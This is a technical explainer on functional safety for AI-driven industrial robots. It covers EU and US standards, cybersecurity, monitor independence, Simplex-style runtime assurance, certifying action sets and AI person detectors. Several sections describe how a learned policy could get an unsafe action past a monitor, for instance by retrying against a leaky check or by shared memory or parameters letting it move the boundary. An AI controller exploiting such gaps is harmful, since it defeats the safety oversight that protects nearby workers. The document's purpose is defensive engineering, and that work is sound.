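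The missing record is a weakness, but the Omnibus caused only part of the delay. The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products were originally due by August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for other products too. Machinery faces no further delay if the Commission meets its deadline. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and its limits on self-evolving behaviour apply in full. The more immediate problem is that from January 2027 notified bodies must assess learned safety components without detailed legal requirements for them.

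### Standards and OSHA in the United States

US law has no equivalent of the CE marking for robots. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, published the national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in October 2025. According to ANSI, the standard's first two parts are harmonised with ISO 10218:2025. A third part, which has no counterpart in ISO 10218, sets requirements for companies that use robot cells.

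The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not certify robots and has no regulation specific to them. It mainly regulates employers, who must guard dangerous machines, isolate them from power during servicing, and, under the general duty clause, keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

R15.06 is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and knew a practical remedy. If the arm struck an employee in the bin zone, the employer would have to explain why the cell lacked a protection that the standard describes, and could not do so by producing a certificate for the scanner.

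OSHA also recognises private laboratories that test and certify certain products, especially electrical equipment. A laboratory's mark shows that the product met a named test standard, but it does not establish the performance level of the cell's safety functions.

### Cybersecurity

An attacker who can change the position of the boundary plane can send the arm into the aisle without breaking any hardware. The checksum that protects the controller's parameters against random corruption won't stop the attacker, who can calculate a new one to match. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore includes cybersecurity requirements.

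SGS says it confirmed in February 2026 that Dobot's CR 30H robots met all the cybersecurity elements of ISO 10218-1:2025. Its assessors examined the threat analysis, user access, communication, configuration protection, open ports and software updates. SGS's headline uses the word "certification", but the document is a "Verification of Conformity" and covers only the cybersecurity part of the standard. A buyer would need other evidence for the robot's safety functions.

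SGS also writes that its team worked with Dobot to refine the product's design. This probably made the robot more secure, but it means SGS assessed a design it had helped improve. The rule against consultancy in product certification is meant to prevent this.

For the technical detail, manufacturers commonly use IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers the development process, and Part 4-2 covers the requirements for individual components. The security levels in the series range from 1, which protects against accidental or casual violations, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels are unrelated to SIL, so a controller can reach SIL 3 against its own faults and still accept a new boundary from anyone on the network.

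The integrator first groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and then controls the connections between them. The safety controller would form one zone and the computer that runs the learned policy another. The connection might let the policy's computer read the arm's status but block any message that changes a parameter. The controller should also accept new firmware only with a valid digital signature, because an attacker who alters the firmware can recalculate a checksum but not a signature.

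A manufacturer may want to close a security gap within days, but the safety certificate covers the old version of the software, and re-assessment takes longer. If the network software is separate and the manufacturer has shown that it cannot interfere with the safety software, the manufacturer can usually update it without repeating the safety assessment. Otherwise, until the assessor has finished, the owner has to disconnect the controller from the network, stop using the arm, or accept a known security gap.

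## How is the monitor kept independent of the AI it supervises?

The developers of the arm's learned policy may want to release a new version every few weeks, which is practical only if nobody has to repeat the safety argument each time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that, in principle, a monitor that makes no assumptions about how a controller works does not need to be verified again when the controller changes. They add that some confidence in the controller itself is still needed.

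The monitor has to keep working whatever the AI's software does. This requires freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one component cannot cause a dangerous failure in another. A monitor lacks it if, for example, a bug in the AI's program can overwrite the stored position of the boundary. The monitor also needs protection against common causes of failure, such as a voltage dip that disrupts both computers at once.

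If the monitor were not independent of the AI policy, IEC 61508 would require the policy to meet the monitor's safety integrity level (SIL). That is unrealistic because an assessor cannot trace numbered requirements to the millions of weights in a neural network.

### Eight ways to lose independence

| Shared item | What can go wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A frozen camera image misleads the policy and the monitor | Give the monitor its own rated sensors |
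| Processor | The neural network keeps the processor busy and the boundary check runs late | Use a separate processor, or reserve a core and add a watchdog |
| Memory | The policy's program overwrites the monitored limit | Use separate memory, or hardware that blocks such access |
| Clock | A slow clock delays the check and the timer that should notice the delay | Give the monitor its own clock and compare it with another |
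| Power | A sudden load on the graphics processor lowers the monitor's supply voltage | Use a separate supply and switch off if the voltage leaves its range |
| Network | Camera images hold up the stop signal | Use a separate cable, or a protocol that detects delay |
| Parameters | The policy's computer moves the boundary | Let that computer read the parameters but not write them |
| Path to the motors | The policy's commands reach a motor that the monitor cannot switch off | Put the shut-off after the point where all commands arrive |

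Sharing a sensor between the monitor and the AI is less risky if the monitor's side controls it. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a rover whose safety software reads the laser scanner and passes the distances to a neural network. The network cannot alter the readings, but a scanner fault still affects both the network and the safety software. Passing data from the AI to the monitor is riskier. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) write that safety standards prohibit a monitor from using unverifiable AI outputs, and derive conditions under which they consider it acceptable.

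It is easy to accidentally leave the AI in control of a motor that the monitor cannot shut off. Safe torque off (STO) acts inside the drive, so it works whichever computer sent the command, but only on drives that someone has connected to the shut-off circuit. If the factory later mounts the arm on a motorised track and doesn't connect the track's drive to that circuit, the AI could still carry the stopped arm into the aisle.

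### Separate controller, safety island or hypervisor

A separate safety controller is the easiest to justify. It has its own processor, memory, clock and power supply, reads the scanner and encoders directly, and controls the drives' shut-off inputs. The computer running the AI policy receives status messages from the controller but cannot send messages back. An assessor can check most of this on the wiring diagram. Both computers may share the mains supply, but a power loss is safe because springs then close the arm's brakes.

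Separate computers take up space, add weight and use more power. Nesti and colleagues consider them unsuitable for machines with tight limits on all three, which would include many drones and humanoids. Chip makers therefore offer a safety island, a small group of processors on the same chip as the main ones but with its own resources.

NVIDIA describes such an island in a June 2026 safety brief for its robot computer, IGX Thor. The island has redundant processors and its own memory, power rail and clocks. According to NVIDIA's launch post, it also has its own inputs and outputs. A separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board that carries the computer module works with the chip to monitor faults and trigger a safe response. In the brief, NVIDIA calls the whole chip "compatible up to" SIL 2 for random hardware failures, and the island up to SIL 3.

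These descriptions come from the vendor. In its brief, the vendor calls the island "maximally independent" because it has separate power and clocks, but that is a weaker claim than full independence. The island and the main processors still share a piece of silicon, so overheating or physical damage could affect both. This makes the external microcontroller valuable, provided it can stop the machine by itself when the chip fails.

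A hypervisor divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. NVIDIA offers one that runs Linux for AI software and QNX, a real-time operating system, for safety functions. Memory management units and firewalls inside the chip restrict which memory and devices each program can reach. A watchdog limits how long a task may run on the graphics processor. NVIDIA calls these features "support" for freedom from interference, so the designer still has to configure them and show that they are sufficient.

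Protecting the contents of memory does not protect the monitor's timing. Nesti and colleagues therefore used a hypervisor that also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each virtual machine. They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright. The neural network ran under Linux on three processor cores, and the safety software ran under a real-time operating system on one. Only the safety software could read the sensors or drive the motor.

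In 10,000 measurements, the safety software's individual steps each took less than 4 microseconds. The round trip through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest only just fit within the 4-millisecond control cycle. The monitor checks whether each result is fresh and switches to a simple controller if it isn't, so a late result reduces performance but not safety. The measurements do not prove a worst case for the monitor's own timing, which would need the static analysis described earlier.

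| Arrangement | Still shared | Main evidence needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety controller | Mains supply, cabinet and perhaps the network | Wiring and a list of permitted messages | Fixed machines such as the arm |
| Safety island | Silicon, package and cooling | Analysis of faults that could disable the island and the main processors together | Mobile robots and humanoids |
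| Virtual machines | Also memory, caches and the hypervisor | Timing limits under full AI load, and a hypervisor that meets the monitor's level | Machines with no room for separate hardware |

A separate controller is the better choice for the arm beside the aisle. A shared chip can pass sensor data between programs quickly, which helps when the safety function needs a lot of computing, but the boundary check needs very little. Changing the shared chip's firmware or hypervisor may also reopen the safety assessment, so the developers could lose the freedom to update that they wanted.

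### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Even separate computers may share a network cable. The designer can then treat the network as a black channel and leave all the error checks to the sender and receiver. NVIDIA's brief names three protocols that developers can run over the computer's safety link: FSoE, PROFIsafe and CIP Safety. Protocols of this kind use variations of the same checks:

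| Error | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| Loss | A number is missing from the sequence, or no message arrives in time |
| Delay | A timer runs out before the next valid message |
| Repetition | The sequence number has not advanced |
| Wrong order | The sequence number is not the expected one |
| Corruption | The checksum does not match the contents |
| Wrong sender | The connection's identifier does not match |

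The safety controller regularly sends the drives a message that permits motion, and the drives stop the arm when these messages cease, because a stop must not depend on a stop message arriving. The drives can miss one message without stopping the arm. If camera images delay more than one, the arm stops unnecessarily, but it does not continue into the aisle.

Tolerating missing messages also raises the risk that the drives will accept a corrupted message as valid. If a bad connector corrupted every second message, the drives would treat each corrupted one as missing and keep running. At 100 messages a second, they would receive 180,000 corrupted messages an hour and, with a 32-bit checksum, accept one as valid about every 24,000 hours. If every such message were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be about 40 times the maximum allowed for PL d. The drives should therefore also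 count corrupted messages and stop the arm when there are too many. With a limit of one an hour, the rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

### The Simplex architecture

Separation keeps the monitor working, but the monitor must also act early enough. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running machines. It has three parts:

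- an unverified controller that does the work, here the learned policy
- a verified fallback that can keep the machine safe, here braking to a standstill
- a verified switch that hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this independence as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes what to do, and the monitor determines whether the proposal may reach the machine.

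The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

As in the containment proof, the switch has to act while the machine can still recover. It must block any action that would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the fallback can no longer guarantee safety. Phan et al. (2019) call such an action unrecoverable.

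For the arm, the switch can use the formula from that proof, with the policy's proposed acceleration a in place of the strongest the motors can produce. It permits the proposal only if:

**s ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)**

Suppose the arm is 0.30 metres from the aisle (s) and moving towards it at 1.0 metre per second (v). Its weakest braking (b) is 3.33 metres per second squared, and the longest delay before braking takes effect (T) is 0.1 seconds.

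| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2, speeding up | 0.33 | Brake to a standstill |
| 0, holding speed | 0.25 | Permit |
| −1, slowing down | 0.22 | Permit |

The original check would stop the arm in all three cases. Checking the proposal lets the arm work closer to the aisle, but it relies on the drives carrying out the command that the switch approved. The command must therefore pass through the switch on its way to the drives. If the policy's computer sent separate copies to the switch and the drives, a software fault could make them differ.

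The switch also needs a rule for returning control. The arm's specification requires a manual reset, so the fallback stays in control until someone has checked the arm. Nesti and colleagues had the switch return control of their pendulum to the neural network automatically. They calculated an instability index that is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover. The switch took control from the neural network at 1 and returned it only below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching.

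The simple controller rescued the pendulum after a push, but the experiment does not guarantee that it always would. The switch tested the current state instead of predicting the next one, so between two checks a bad command could have moved the rod to where the controller could not recover it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

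An arm with six moving joints has no such short formula. The switch can instead simulate the braking manoeuvre at every cycle, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulated manoeuvres are more sensitive to errors in the model. The simulation may also take too long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions designs that use a stored safe motion if the check runs out of time.

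### What happens when the AI can try again?

An engineer could replace the formula with a learned check, such as a neural network that estimates whether a proposed motion would enter the aisle. Suppose this check wrongly permits 5 per cent of unsafe motions. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, draft) shows that this error rate is a poor guide to the safety of the whole system if the policy may propose another motion after each refusal.

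With a false-admission rate α and k unsafe proposals, the chance that the check permits at least one is:

**1 − (1 − α)ᵏ**

This formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the check makes the same error on every proposal, further tries don't raise the chance. In the worst case, the errors never overlap, and each try raises the chance by 5 percentage points.

| Unsafe proposals | Same error each time | Independent errors | Errors never overlap |
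|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

An unsafe motion can get past the check without the policy searching for weaknesses in it. Many planners generate a batch of candidate motions and carry out the first one that passes. A better check only delays the problem. If it permitted one in every million unsafe motions, a faulty policy that proposed a new unsafe motion every 5 milliseconds would have a 51 per cent chance of getting one through within an hour, assuming independent errors.

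Letting the AI propose another action after a rejection is harmless if the check permits only safe actions. Bansal and colleagues rely on this in a design for self-driving cars. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the violated limits to the AI software, which calculates a new action. The monitor checks that one too and uses its own safe action if the second attempt also fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe, provided the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe alternative always exists.

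### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor certify a whole set of actions instead of testing proposals one at a time. In the example, with the arm 0.30 metres from the aisle, the formula permits every acceleration up to 1.35 metres per second squared. The policy may choose any acceleration in that set, but the monitor will refuse a higher one, such as 1.4, no matter how often the policy proposes it.

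The relevant probability is now the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this equals the chance that the machine carries out an unsafe action under the worst possible policy, even if that policy has access to the machine's true state and the monitor's calculations. Retraining the policy therefore cannot raise the risk above this probability.

The result depends on a no-bypass rule, under which the machine carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set and otherwise uses the fallback. The policy has no other route to the motors and cannot enlarge the set. A monitor that skipped the check whenever the policy reported high confidence would break the rule, because a faulty policy could report high confidence every time. The policy can safely request a smaller set, such as one with a lower speed limit near the bins.

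Over a period of operation, the probability that the machine violates its safety requirement is at most:

**Γ + Σε + η**

| Term | Meaning | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | Chance that the true state is ever outside the range the monitor has calculated | The gripper is longer than the stored value |
| Σε | Sum, over all checks, of the chance that the calculation includes an unsafe action | A learned check misjudges a motion |
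| η | Chance that the design's other assumptions fail | The brakes are weaker than b |

The three limits have to hold for every possible policy. A new policy that triggers a hundred stops a day instead of five uses up the brakes' rated cycles 20 times as fast. If the technician still inspects the brakes once a year, η may no longer hold, even though the monitor hasn't changed. The owner should schedule inspections by the number of stops instead. The theorem covers only one monitor on the path to the motors, so a machine with several separate monitors would need further analysis.

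The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Its arithmetic is easy to check, but to apply the theorem to a real machine, the designer has to find Γ and η. Most of the evidence for them comes from the tests and hardware analysis that a conventional monitor needs anyway.

### The risk that remains in state estimation

The middle term, Σε, grows with every check. Checking every 5 milliseconds means 720,000 checks an hour. If each check had a one-in-a-billion chance of including an unsafe action, the term would reach 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 720 times the ceiling of PL d. This is an upper limit, so the real risk may be lower, but it can't be used to support a safety claim.

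A deterministic calculation can remove this term, but only if the developer proves that the calculation never includes an action that is unsafe anywhere in the estimated range. A single proof makes ε zero for every check. The limit then becomes Γ + η, and the statistical risk in operation comes from estimating the machine's state.

The monitor permits only actions that are safe for every state within the range of measurement error. Suppose it can measure the arm's distance from the aisle to within 1 centimetre and its speed to within 0.05 metres per second. It must then use the worst case, a distance of 0.29 metres and a speed of 1.05 metres per second, which lowers the highest permitted acceleration from 1.35 to 0.53 metres per second squared. Less accurate sensors therefore make the arm slower but not less safe, as long as the stated error range is correct.

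That range is easy to get wrong. The arm has six joint angles and six joint speeds. If an engineer gives each a range that is correct 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 12 ranges are correct together only 54 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues also point out that formally correct reasoning can rest on a wrong picture of the world. If the sensors miss a person, later calculations will not account for that person.

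Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any check can do about such gaps. It applies when two situations look similar to the sensors but the same action is safe in only one of them:

**α + β + δ ≥ 1**

Suppose the bin zone is either empty or has an employee crouching behind a steel bin. α is the chance that the monitor permits motion when the employee is there, β is the chance that it refuses motion when the zone is empty, and δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two cases, from 0 to 1. If the data are identical in both cases, δ is 0, and a monitor that lets the arm run 99 per cent of the time when the zone is empty will also let it run at least 99 per cent of the time when someone is hidden there.

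A better algorithm cannot solve this problem. The designer has to add a sensor that sees behind the bin, change the layout so that nobody can hide there, or keep the arm still until someone has checked behind it, which is the purpose of the manual reset in the arm's specification.

### Does frequent intervention change the AI?

An independent monitor can still influence the policy it supervises. If developers train the policy with the monitor switched on, the policy may learn to head for the boundary at full speed because the monitor always stops the machine. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with such a monitor always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it.

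Newer experiments also show benefits. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the monitor and the penalty for triggering it from a simulated quadrotor, and a measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy that had not trained through the safety filter performed its task worse because it had not adapted to the filter. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder for the learned filter to improve. A fixed, rated monitor would not have this second problem because it does not learn.

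It therefore makes sense to train the policy with a simulated copy of the monitor and penalize it for every intervention. The policy's dependence on the monitor does little harm while the real monitor stays in place with the same limits, but it becomes dangerous if someone loosens the limits or installs the policy on an arm with a weaker monitor. The developers should also run the policy in simulation without the monitor and count how often it enters the aisle. This test gives the owner some of the confidence in the controller that Hobbs and colleagues consider necessary.

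Frequent stops also create pressure to loosen the monitor. If each reset takes three minutes, a hundred stops a day halt production for five hours, and a manager will soon ask whether the boundary could move a few centimetres. Because of this problem, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

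That ranking suits a pilot who can usually avoid the ground without help. Employees in the aisle have no such control over the arm, so the boundary has to take priority over production. The owner can reduce stops without moving the boundary. An unrated limit inside the rated one can slow the arm early, and the monitor can send the policy the set of actions it will permit, as in the design by Bansal and colleagues. If that set is properly certified, even a faulty policy cannot use it to cross the boundary. If the stops continue, the developers should correct the policy.

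A forklift loading a trailer can slow to a crawl or stop because its sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. In NVIDIA's concept for automated trailer loading, cameras and neural networks check whether the loading area is empty. If they find it empty, a program on the safety island mutes the forklift's own protection while the forklift works inside the trailer. The island can protect that program from interference, but if the networks fail to detect a worker, the program could still mute the protection with the worker there.

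## Can AI perception be part of a safety-rated function?

A laser scanner stops the arm whenever something solid enough to reflect its light enters the bin zone. It can't tell an employee from a pallet, so a stray pallet stops production too. A camera with a neural network could tell them apart and let the arm keep working beside the pallet. But the arm would also keep working beside any employee the network failed to recognise.

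Suppose the network misses an employee in a grey jacket who is kneeling next to a grey bin. Nothing in the computer has broken, so the PFH does not cover the error, and a second computer with the same network would repeat it. A code review would not find it, because the program carries out every calculation as intended. The miss is technically a systematic failure, since the same image always produces the same wrong answer. The usual precautions against such failures start from a written specification, but nobody has written one for how to recognise a person, and the developers chose training images instead.

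Developers can add images of kneeling people in grey and retrain the network, but retraining may change its response to any other image. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the unchanged Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, points out that new data for one risk can affect the measures against others. Developers therefore have to test the whole network again after retraining, whereas a programmer who corrects the boundary check can test that correction separately.

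### What TR 5469 recommends

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that detects people and triggers the stop
- a conventional safety function that guards an AI-controlled machine, such as the boundary monitor beside the aisle
- AI that helps engineers develop a safety function

The report divides these uses into six usage levels. The examples in the table apply them to the arm.

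| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety-related system | A network detects people in the bin zone and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works within that system but makes no decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the scanner's signals |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make automated decisions | A program writes part of the boundary check |
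| B2 | Helps with development, without automated decisions | A program suggests test cases |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A camera slows the arm early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Sits outside and cannot affect the safety function | A program on a separate computer counts finished parts |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet the existing functional safety standards. An example is a simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the problem, but known additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component can have parts in different classes. The software library that multiplies a network's numbers may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

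For levels A1 to C, TR 5469 recommends the existing standards for Class I and the existing principles plus additional requirements for Class II. It offers no route for Class III. At these levels, the AI must have finished learning before it goes into use. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, and the AI may keep learning.

The person detector belongs at A1 and, at best, in Class II. The arm's learned policy is harder to place. It runs on a separate computer, which suggests level D, but the report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. To argue for level D, the designer would have to show that the boundary function works however often the policy triggers it.

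For Class II, the architecture matters a great deal. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three patterns from the draft: a conventional back-up that takes over, a conventional supervisor that limits what the AI may do, and several AI components whose outputs the system combines. The back-up and the supervisor suit a controller, as in the Simplex architecture. They are less useful for a detector, because a back-up would have to detect people on its own to determine that the network had missed one.

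Combining several networks works only if they make different mistakes. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data and types of sensor. If two networks each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If one network also misses a tenth of the people the other misses, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases.

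### How much testing does a detector need?

TR 5469 recommends testing a person detector on a large database, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the required confidence. It gives no specific size, but the example's figures are enough to estimate one.

The bin-zone function's hardware already accounts for 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour that PL d permits. If a camera replaced the scanner and its hardware were equally reliable, 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ would remain for missed people. Employees enter 1.25 times an hour, so the network could miss at most one entry in 2.45 million. ISO 13849-1 does not require designers to add misses to hardware failures in this way. But if the network misses people far more often than the hardware fails, a low PFH is weak evidence that the employees are safe.

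To show this miss rate with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 7.4 million independent entries without a miss. A single miss raises the number to 11.6 million. Collecting 7.4 million entries from the arm's own bin zone would take about 670 years, even if the factory ran around the clock.

The tester cannot save time by counting images instead of entries. The images from one entry show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a network that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in the next. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 300 images of a ten-second entry, so 7.4 million images come from fewer than 25,000 entries. Those entries would support a claim of at most one miss in about 8,200.

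Correlated images also weaken any safety argument based on the network having several chances to detect someone. Suppose the separation distance leaves time for three images, and the network misses a person in 1 per cent of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the person in all three images once in a million entries. But suppose one entry in 1,000 involves someone the network can barely recognise and misses in 90 per cent of images. The average miss rate per image rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, but the network now misses the person in all three images once in about 1,400 entries.

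The test set also has to resemble actual use. If 1 per cent of entries happen in conditions missing from the tests, such as low winter sun, and the network misses one person in 100 under those conditions, it misses one entry in 10,000. The network could have a perfect score on the test set and still miss people at this rate, which is 245 times the permitted one.

TR 5469 therefore links the test data to the risk assessment through four questions. For the bin zone, they are roughly these:

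1. Does the set include every dangerous situation in the risk assessment, such as a person crouching behind a bin?
2. Does it cover the reasonable variations of each situation, such as different clothing, body sizes and lighting?
3. Are there enough examples of each, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the network give the same answer when an image changes in ways that should not matter?

Simulated images can fill gaps in the set, but testers have to show that the network responds to them as it does to real ones. Testers should also keep their images away from the people who train the network, because a network can score well on images it was trained on.

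### Monitoring the detector's input

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test set, so the system needs to detect when conditions have changed. Ordinary code can detect a frozen image, a covered lens or a dark room. Unfamiliar content is much harder to detect. An image of someone in a reflective cape may have normal brightness and contrast even if the training data contained no such clothing.

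Engineers have several methods for this, all of which TR 5469 describes:

- **Anomaly detection.** A program measures how far the image differs from the training data.
- **Disagreement.** Several networks examine the same image, and the system treats different answers as a warning.
- **A second network.** A simpler network learns to predict how reliable the first one's answer is.
- **Output checks.** Code compares the result with what is physically possible. For example, a person cannot vanish from the middle of the bin zone between two images.

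The detector's own confidence score is a poor substitute, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

If the monitor finds a problem, the arm has to stop as though the camera had detected a person. Frequent false alarms would make this impractical. At 30 images a second, one false alarm per 100,000 images would stop the arm about once an hour.

The monitor can also miss unfamiliar conditions. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of the entries under winter sun and its errors are independent of the detector's. Undetected misses then fall from one entry in 10,000 to one in a million, which is still more than twice the permitted rate. The actual rate could be higher, because the detector may fail on the same images that the monitor fails to flag. An input monitor therefore reduces the risk from unfamiliar conditions, but the designer needs test evidence for the monitor as well.

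### A forklift whose protection AI can mute

NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, which includes the trailer-loading design, shows what happens when a safety function depends on such a detector. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* describes the chain from the cameras to the forklift:

1. Neural networks find people and forklifts in the camera images. They report anyone or anything that crosses a virtual line at the trailer's entrance, and any person in a restricted area near it.
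2. A component called the Safety AI Monitor can mark a camera's data as invalid. The system can also mark the perception software as untrustworthy.
3. The Safety Event Integrator combines the reports and marks old ones as stale.
4. The Safety Decision Maker sends the forklift a command to mute or unmute its protection.

The decision maker is a small state machine. It mutes the protection only if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero, and the restricted area is clear. An engineer can easily test every combination of these three conditions. The program can run on the chip's safety island or on the main processors, which lack the island's isolation. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the logic to the integrator, so two warehouses using the blueprint may follow different rules.

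The count of people is the weak point. It changes only when the networks see someone cross the line, so one missed crossing can leave it wrong for as long as the person stays inside:

| Event | Do the networks detect it? | Count | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A enters the trailer | Yes | 1 | Unmute |
| Worker B enters close behind A | No | 1 | Unmute |
| Worker A leaves | Yes | 0 | Unmute, because the forklift is outside |
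| The forklift enters | Yes | 0 | Mute, with worker B inside |

A laser scanner that misses someone in one sweep can detect them in the next. Here, the network may have missed worker B ten minutes earlier, and the error remains uncorrected even though every later part of the system works correctly.

NVIDIA does protect the chain against many other faults. The decision maker checks its messages much as a receiver on a black channel does. If events stop arriving or the integrator fails, it unmutes the protection and keeps repeating the command until someone or something requests a release. The integrator of the warehouse system should still examine three details:

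- The software sends a heartbeat, a regular sign that it is running, every 2 seconds. The reference software for another use tolerates ten missed heartbeats by default. A person can walk 32 metres in those 20 seconds, so the separate limit on the age of events has to be much shorter.
- The decision maker discards reports from an invalid camera. NVIDIA lists the failure of all sensors among the faults that force the safe state, but not the failure of one. If a single camera covers the entrance, its failure has to end the muting too.
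- A release resets the decision maker's internal state. If this sets the count to zero, the system forgets anyone still in the trailer. NVIDIA's sample receiver, which simulates the forklift's side, even requests one release automatically after it starts. A real installation should require someone to check the trailer first.

TÜV Rheinland's inspection, which covered only the concept, does not establish how often the cameras miss people.

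The miss rate matters because muting removes the protection that would otherwise catch the error. Suppose the forklift's own protection meets PL d, the forklift enters trailers 30 times an hour, and somebody is inside on one entry in 1,000. If the networks miss one person in 1,000, they mute the protection with someone inside 3 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is 30 times the upper limit for PL d. They would have to miss fewer than one person in 30,000 to stay below that limit.

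The result is different if the AI can only add stops. Suppose the same cameras could stop the forklift but never mute its protection. If they missed worker B, the forklift's own sensors would still be on, and its protection would still meet PL d. Even a mediocre detector could prevent some accidents this way, and its false alarms would only cause delays.

NVIDIA's other example is closer to this arrangement. Cameras measure the distance between a person and a humanoid robot, and the robot slows when that distance falls below 2 metres and stops when it falls below 1 metre. This works as an additional layer if the robot keeps its own rated protection. It would not be enough alone for the arm beside the aisle, which needs 1.20 metres at 1.0 metre per second. The sample receiver also collects commands for 0.1 seconds before acting, which would use up the arm's whole reaction time.

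An additional layer needs a safety rating once someone relies on it to prevent injuries. For example, if the designer shrinks the scanner's field because the cameras usually slow the arm in time, the arm could injure a person the cameras miss.

The trailer design can't use the cameras only to add stops, because the forklift's own sensors would then prevent loading. But the integrator could require a worker to confirm that the trailer is empty before muting is first allowed, and let the cameras only withdraw that permission. The networks would then not be the only check for people already inside, but they would still have to detect anyone who entered later.

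### A language model that extracts the limits

AI can also help write the rules that a safety function enforces. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model during design to extract requirements from ISO 13849-1 and turn them into a formula, which an engineer has to verify. The language model is not used during operation. Ordinary code checks the distance to the nearest person against the formula, but that distance still comes from a neural network that finds people in camera images. Under TR 5469, the language model belongs at level B and the detector at A1.

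The formula requires the distance between person and robot to be at least:

**v × T + 1.5 × d**

Here v is the highest speed at which the person and the robot approach each other, T is the delay before the system gives the stop signal, and d is the robot's longest braking distance. The formula has no separate term for the distance the person walks while the robot brakes, so only the extra half of d can cover any of it. With the arm's figures and the longest delay Huang and colleagues measured, the formula gives 0.37 metres. The formula in ISO 10218-2 gives 0.78 metres for the same delay, even without its allowances for reach and measurement errors.

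An engineer who knew ISO 10218-2 would notice the missing term. The researchers gave the model ISO 13849-1, which covers how to rate a control system, not separation distances. They did not measure how accurately the model extracts requirements, so the study offers little evidence that this step is reliable.

The tests focused on the hardware, two identical low-cost computers that work in parallel and monitor each other. Across 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds. The slowest cycle observed took 58 milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues call the worst case, but slower cycles remain possible. At the average delay, the computer runs about 100,000 cycles an hour, and the test cannot rule out that about 30 of them would take longer than 58 milliseconds. The program limits the danger by ordering an emergency stop when a cycle takes too long.

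They also injected four faults:

| Fault | Time to detect it |
|---|---|
| The neural network's processor hangs | 2 milliseconds |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 milliseconds |
| The other computer's heartbeat stops | 52 milliseconds |
| A sensor fails | 2,010 milliseconds |

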